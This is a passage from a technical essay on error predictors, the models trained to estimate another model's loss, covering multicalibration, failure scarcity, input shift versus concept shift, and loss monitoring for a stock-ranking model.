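Anyone who can run an error predictor beside a frozen classifier can usually also correct the classifier's output, so this defence mostly fails for probability forecasts. It holds when the output must stay unchanged, for example because a hospital may use or ignore a licensed device's result but may not alter it. Correction also needs enough data. Hansen and colleagues found that multicalibration algorithms overfit easily and are sensitive to their settings, and an error predictor trained on the same few examples would have similar problems.

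**The second model has other information.** This can give it an advantage over a well-trained model. A classifier may be multicalibrated for everything visible in an X-ray and still be wrong for patients with a certain medical history. A hospital with those histories could use them to predict the errors. But it could also use them to improve the forecasts, as Gollakota and colleagues acknowledge. Outside information is therefore a reason to add a second model, but not to have it predict losses instead of outcomes.

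**The size of an error can be predictable when its sign is not, but for a binary classifier this gives an error predictor no advantage.** Suppose a forecast of 0.7 is too low for half of the cases, where the true rate is 0.9, and too high for the other half, where it is 0.5. If no available information distinguishes the two halves, the average loss is 0.21, which equals the self-entropy estimate.

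The defence does work for a model that predicts a number without any measure of spread. Suppose a temperature forecast misses by 3 degrees on windy days and by 0.5 degrees on calm ones, and is too high and too low equally often. No adjustment to the forecast helps, but an error predictor can learn that the squared error is 9 on windy days and 0.25 on calm ones. If nothing recorded about the day predicts the direction of the miss, this error counts as noise. The error predictor then helps estimate total risk but does not reveal any excess risk. A model that also outputs a noise variance has its own loss estimate, and the owner can replace a wrong variance just as they can replace a wrong probability.

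Hu, Pezzotti and Welling (2020), in *Learning to Predict Error for MRI Reconstruction*, made much the same distinction before DEUP. They split a regression error into a systematic part, which is predictable if the true target varies smoothly, and a random part, for which one can estimate only the variance. They trained one network to reconstruct knee scans from incomplete measurements and a second to predict the absolute error. With a quarter of the usual measurements, the second network's estimates were about 11% closer to the real errors than those of the best dropout or ensemble method, even after they rescaled the other methods' estimates. Some of this gain may come from the first network, whose reconstructions were more accurate and so left smaller errors to predict. The objection still applies to the systematic part, since a network that predicted its sign could have improved the reconstructions.

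**Some outputs carry no estimate of their own loss.** The theorem doesn't affect this argument for error predictors, because there is no self-entropy estimate to beat. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of image segmentation, in which a model outlines the objects in a picture. The reconstructed scans are another example. Hu and colleagues add that a second network is useful in practice in such cases because the first is often trained on a combination of losses to which it is hard to add a noise term.

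The theorem applies to a language model's stated confidence in a written answer, because we can treat that confidence as a forecast of a two-valued outcome, whether the answer is right. When the Generalized Correctness Model gives better probabilities than the answering model, the answering model's confidence is not multicalibrated, and the remedy is to replace it with the better probabilities. This does not by itself correct a wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, learning that "yes" has only a 20% chance of being right is enough to switch to "no", but the same estimate for an answer to an open question does not supply a better answer, so predicting the error may be the only repair available.

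## Where error predictors fail

An error predictor is itself a model fitted to past data, so it can fail for the same reasons as the main predictor, even where predicting the error is the only repair available.

### The error predictor's own hypothesis class

DEUP's regression recovers the point-wise risk only if the error predictor is flexible enough to represent it. Otherwise, with plenty of data, it converges to the function in its class that is closest to the risk on average. For the best line through the parabola, the risk is a fourth-degree curve. The best error predictor that is linear in x predicts the overall average, 0.0989, at every input. With an added x² term, the best prediction is 0.035 + 0.190x².

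| x | Average held-out loss | Error predictor linear in x | Error predictor with an x² term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 0.577 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.099 | 0.226 |

The x² term improves the estimate at x = 1, though it is still only half the true value, and makes the estimate worse in the middle. The estimate is lowest at x = 0, where the line is off by 1/3, and almost three times as high at x = 0.577, where the line is exactly right. Someone using these estimates to decide which predictions to check would check the middle last.

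More held-out losses do not help, and neither does comparing several error predictors of the same kind. Linear error predictors fitted to bootstrap resamples of 10,000 losses would give estimates at x = 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.003, but all of them would be about 0.355 too low.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves a similar result for pipelines of AI agents. A pipeline's reliability depends on how often its parts fail together, so an analyst might fit a standard model of this dependence and use the bootstrap to estimate a lower limit on reliability. If the fitted model overstates the reliability, the limit is above the true value once there is enough data, with "no visible symptom".

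One could train a third model on the error predictor's mistakes. If it has an x⁴ term and predicts the signed difference between the observed loss and the error predictor's estimate, it will learn exactly what the error predictor misses, but adding that term to the error predictor would do the same. If the third model predicts the squared difference instead, its target also includes the random variation in individual losses, so one must again separate noise from misfit. The third model's hypothesis class may also be wrong.

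A third model is most likely to help if it differs from the other two. In an experiment with 18,000 missions, Bhardwaj and colleagues had one AI agent hand its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same language model, both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. Some of this overlap may have occurred because the second agent inherited the first one's bad work, but replacing the second agent with a different model significantly weakened the association between their failures.

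New outcomes can be used to check an error predictor without relying on any model of the errors. Of 200 new inputs, about 20 will lie within 0.1 of either end of the range. Their observed losses will average about 0.34, with a standard error of 0.03, while the error predictor with the x² term gives an average of 0.21. Comparing the predictions of several copies of that error predictor cannot reveal the gap, because they all lack the x⁴ term that contributes to the observed losses.

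The analyst still has to choose which inputs to group together. The error predictor matches the overall average by construction, so checking that average would not reveal a problem. Comparing the left and right halves of the range would not reveal one either, because the errors are symmetric.

Lahlou and colleagues leave the theory of DEUP under misspecification to future work. A more flexible error predictor is the obvious practical remedy, but it needs many losses to learn from. In the 10-dimensional optimisation test, just adding the input x caused the error predictor to overfit.

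### Too few failures to learn from

A more accurate main predictor leaves fewer failures for the error predictor to learn from. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of cases, 1,000 held-out cases contain about 10 failures, usually between 4 and 16. If its error rate falls to 0.1%, 1,000 cases contain about one failure, and collecting 100 failures takes about 100,000 labelled cases.

Ten failures are enough to estimate the overall error rate roughly, but not to learn where the errors occur. Suppose one group makes up a tenth of the cases and has an error rate of 2% instead of 1%. Among 1,000 cases, we would expect two failures in this group instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. We would need about 18,000 cases in total for the difference to reach three standard errors.

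Rare and costly failures are even harder to predict. A kind of failure that affects one case in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 held-out cases, and an error predictor trained on those cases would then have no examples of it to learn from. Even if no failure appears, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 0.3%. If each failure costs $1 million, the data are compatible with an expected loss of $3,000 per case.

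Corbière and colleagues measured how this shortage affects ConfidNet, their network that predicts the probability of the true class. They trained it once on the classifier's training images and once on a held-out 10% of the images. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which is roughly the share of flagged cases that are real errors, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose.

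| Task | Learning from training images | Learning from held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 57.3% | 33.4% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 43.9% | 34.2% |
| House numbers | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 73.7% | 73.9% |
| Road scenes, classified pixel by pixel | 50.3% | 50.2% |

In principle, an error predictor should learn from held-out losses, but these gave much worse results than training losses on the digits, where the classifiers were more than 97% accurate and so made few errors to learn from. The held-out sets were also smaller than the training sets, but the results on the photographs with 100 classes suggest that the number of errors matters more than the number of images. The classifier there made about 2,000 errors on 45,000 training images (96% accuracy) and 1,700 on 5,000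 held-out images (66% accuracy), and the two sets gave almost equal results.

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) trained a classifier to output its own confidence. The estimates quickly deteriorated once the network had fitted every training example. It had no mistakes left to learn from and began to assign low confidence to easy cases.

When failures are scarce, an error predictor is also hard to evaluate. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) predicts how robots will fail when a model controls them from camera images and written instructions. On one benchmark, the smallest classes of failure had only 6 to 16 examples even after merging. One example could therefore change a class's accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points, and the paper leaves that benchmark out of the comparison.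 In one test in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), 18 of 30 small random samples contained no failures, so each gave an estimated accuracy of 100% for the network.

Cross-validation is one partial remedy for a shortage of failures to train on. At a 1% error rate, cross-validation on 10,000 examples yields about 100 failures, whereas holding out a fifth of the examples yields about 20. Repeating cross-validation with new splits produces more loss values but no new examples, so it cannot reveal kinds of failure that are absent from the data.

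Another remedy is to learn from near misses as well as failures, as ConfidNet does by predicting the true-class probability. When Corbière and colleagues trained it on right-or-wrong labels instead, the score fell from 49.9% to 48.0% on the 10-class photographs and from 50.5% to 49.0% on the road scenes. Both drops are small, and near misses help with serious failures only if the two have similar causes.

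Developers can also give failures more weight. *Distance-Based Learning from Errors for Confidence Calibration* (2019) goes further and trains its confidence model only on misclassified examples, because correct ones would otherwise dominate. Weighting raises the error predictor's estimates. If the true chance of failure is 1% and each failure counts 99 times, the estimate becomes 50%. Developers can convert this back to the true scale, but giving ten failures more weight adds no information beyond those ten examples.

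*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* suggests adding artificial errors to the error predictor's training data, using images altered to fool the classifier or blends of two images. These help to the extent that they resemble the errors the classifier will make in use.

The last option is to label cases where failures seem likely. The sampling methods in *Operation is the hardest teacher* choose these cases using signals such as the network's confidence, and they found more failures than random sampling did. But a search guided by low confidence tends to miss confident mistakes, so some of the cases to label should still be chosen at random.

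### When the inputs change

An error predictor also depends on future data resembling past data. The inputs can change while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, as when a hospital starts to see older patients. The point-wise risk does not change, but the error predictor must now estimate it for inputs on which it has little or no data.

How well this works depends on how the error predictor extrapolates. At x = 2 in the straight-line example, the line predicts 0.33 but the true mean is 4, so the expected squared loss is 13.5. A fourth-degree error predictor that has learned the right curve between −1 and 1 would predict this loss correctly. The one with only an x² term would predict 0.80, and the linear one 0.099. Real error predictors rarely have exactly the right form, and the correctness predictors for language models needed recalibration on new questions.

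Features such as the density of the training data around an input can at least show that the input is unusual. A few labelled cases from the same unfamiliar region are better, because they show how large the model's errors are there.

### Why the inputs cannot reveal concept shift

In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs look the same. Suppose the true mean in the straight-line example changes from x² to −x². The line's average loss rises from 0.099 to 0.543, and its loss at x = 1 rises from 0.454 to 1.788. The error predictor still returns 0.454 at x = 1 because its input has not changed.

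Pooling an error predictor's estimates over many cases does not help. Let g be any fixed function of the inputs, such as a trained error predictor, and suppose a program decides whether to raise an alarm based on the values g(x₁), …, g(x_N).

1. Each input determines its value of g, so the program raises the alarm exactly when the inputs (x₁, …, x_N) fall in some set A.
2. Let P₀(A) be the probability of an alarm before the change and P₁(A) the probability after it. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates in the two situations, is ½[P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)].
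3. Under concept shift the inputs have the same joint distribution before and after, so P₁(A) = P₀(A). The balanced accuracy is exactly ½, as good as a coin toss, for every choice of g, every alarm rule and every N.

If the joint distribution of the inputs changes, P₁(A) − P₀(A) can be at most δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. The balanced accuracy is then at most ½(1 + δ). Ursina Sanderink states this bound in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* and notes that researchers who study changing data already knew well that beating chance is impossible when δ = 0.

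The proof also covers disagreement between fixed models and any measure of how unusual the inputs are, but not information from outside the inputs, such as news that a law has changed. It requires the inputs to keep the same *joint* distribution. If each stock's data look normal on their own but all the stocks start moving together, the spread of the estimates may reveal the change.

Sanderink illustrated both cases with an image classifier and a DEUP error predictor. For the input change, Sanderink applied 19 kinds of corruption at five severities, making 95 batches of 10,000 photographs each. A batch's average predicted error had an AUROC of 0.955 for detecting whether the classifier's loss had more than doubled. For the concept shift, the images stayed the same but the labels' meanings changed in 95 random ways, so that "cat" might mean truck. The classifier's average loss ranged from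 0.46 to 16.26, but the average predicted error was identical every time, so the AUROC was 0.500.

The second result was guaranteed, as the paper says, so it illustrates the proof without adding evidence for it. The first result doesn't show that error prediction is especially strong, because a simple measure of the images' typicality scored 0.961 on the same test.

### A stock-ranking model that stopped working

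The study focused on the stock-ranking model described earlier, which ordered up to 100 US stocks by expected return over the next 20 trading days. The median daily rank correlation between the model's scores and the later returns fell from 0.091 through the end of 2023 to 0.017 between January 2024 and February 2025. Over the same two periods, the correlation between the estimated and actual errors for individual stocks rose from 0.142 to 0.192. The error predictor therefore continued to indicate which stocks the model was likely to rank wrongly, even though the model's rankings had lost most of their predictive value.

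Sanderink then averaged the estimates over all stocks each day to see whether they could identify days when the model's ranking would correlate negatively with returns. Over 1,865 days the AUROC was about 0.55. This is expected under concept shift but does not prove it, because noise could also explain the result. Stocks move together, so averaging removes less noise than it would if they were independent. If the estimates for 84 stocks had a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average would be about as noisy as that of nine independent estimates. In the last 84 days the AUROC rose to 0.750, while the inputs were also changing.

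All the performance results come from historical simulations by a single author. The list of stocks is also a problem, because Sanderink compiled it knowing which companies had later become important in AI. The proof doesn't depend on any of this, but the stock results need to be tested on other data.

### What new outcomes reveal, and how late

The proof does not apply to outcomes, because their distribution changes under concept shift. When the parabola turns upside down, ten new losses are usually enough to show that the average loss has risen. A monitor can detect this rise by comparing recent losses with past ones, without a model of where the errors are.

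Monitoring losses can still miss some changes. If the true mean became 2/3 − x², the line's errors would change sign but keep the same size at every input. The loss would look normal, although the signed errors would show the change. The error predictor's estimates would remain correct in this case.

The first cost is waiting for the outcomes. A 20-day return takes 20 trading days to observe. Sanderink shortened the wait by measuring the rank correlation after only five days and adding up the shortfalls:

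C_new = max( 0, C + (usual value − today's value) − allowance )

If the usual value is 0.09 and the allowance is 0.05, a day at −0.06 adds 0.10 to the total, and a day at the usual value subtracts 0.05. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It identified periods of poor ranking with an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.714 for a monitor that waited the full 20 days. Among 21 breakdowns with no visible change in the inputs beforehand, it detected 10 and the slower monitor detected 5. When both detected a breakdown, the faster monitor typically raised its alarm 25 trading days earlier.

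The second cost is collecting enough outcomes to distinguish a real decline from noise. Sanderink estimates the number of trading days needed as

z² v (1 + φ) / ( N Δ² (1 − φ) )

Here Δ is the drop in rank correlation, N is the number of stocks, v is a noise term close to 1, φ is the correlation between one day's measurement and the next, and z is the number of standard errors required, set to 2. With 86 stocks and φ = 0.847, a drop of 0.028 takes about 722 trading days, or nearly three years, to detect. Much of this delay is due to φ, which is high partly because 20-day returns measured on consecutive days share 19 of their days. With φ = 0, the delay would be 60 days. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so at φ = 0.847 a drop of 0.137 would take about 30 days to detect.

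Acting on the alarms also has drawbacks. In the simulation, a program that stopped trading when a longer-term index of past outcomes was poor stayed out of the market on 47% of days. The paper's figures imply that the model's ranking was good on about half of those days. Together with limits on individual positions, these pauses lowered the return relative to its variability from 2.73 to 1.88 and reduced the largest loss in the 2024 crisis period only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

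Early signs matter even more when outcomes take years. A hospital that predicts five-year survival would have to wait five years to see the full effect of a new treatment on its prediction errors. It could instead monitor relapses in the first year, much as the stock monitor uses five-day returns, but this would work only if whatever changes survival also changes early relapses.
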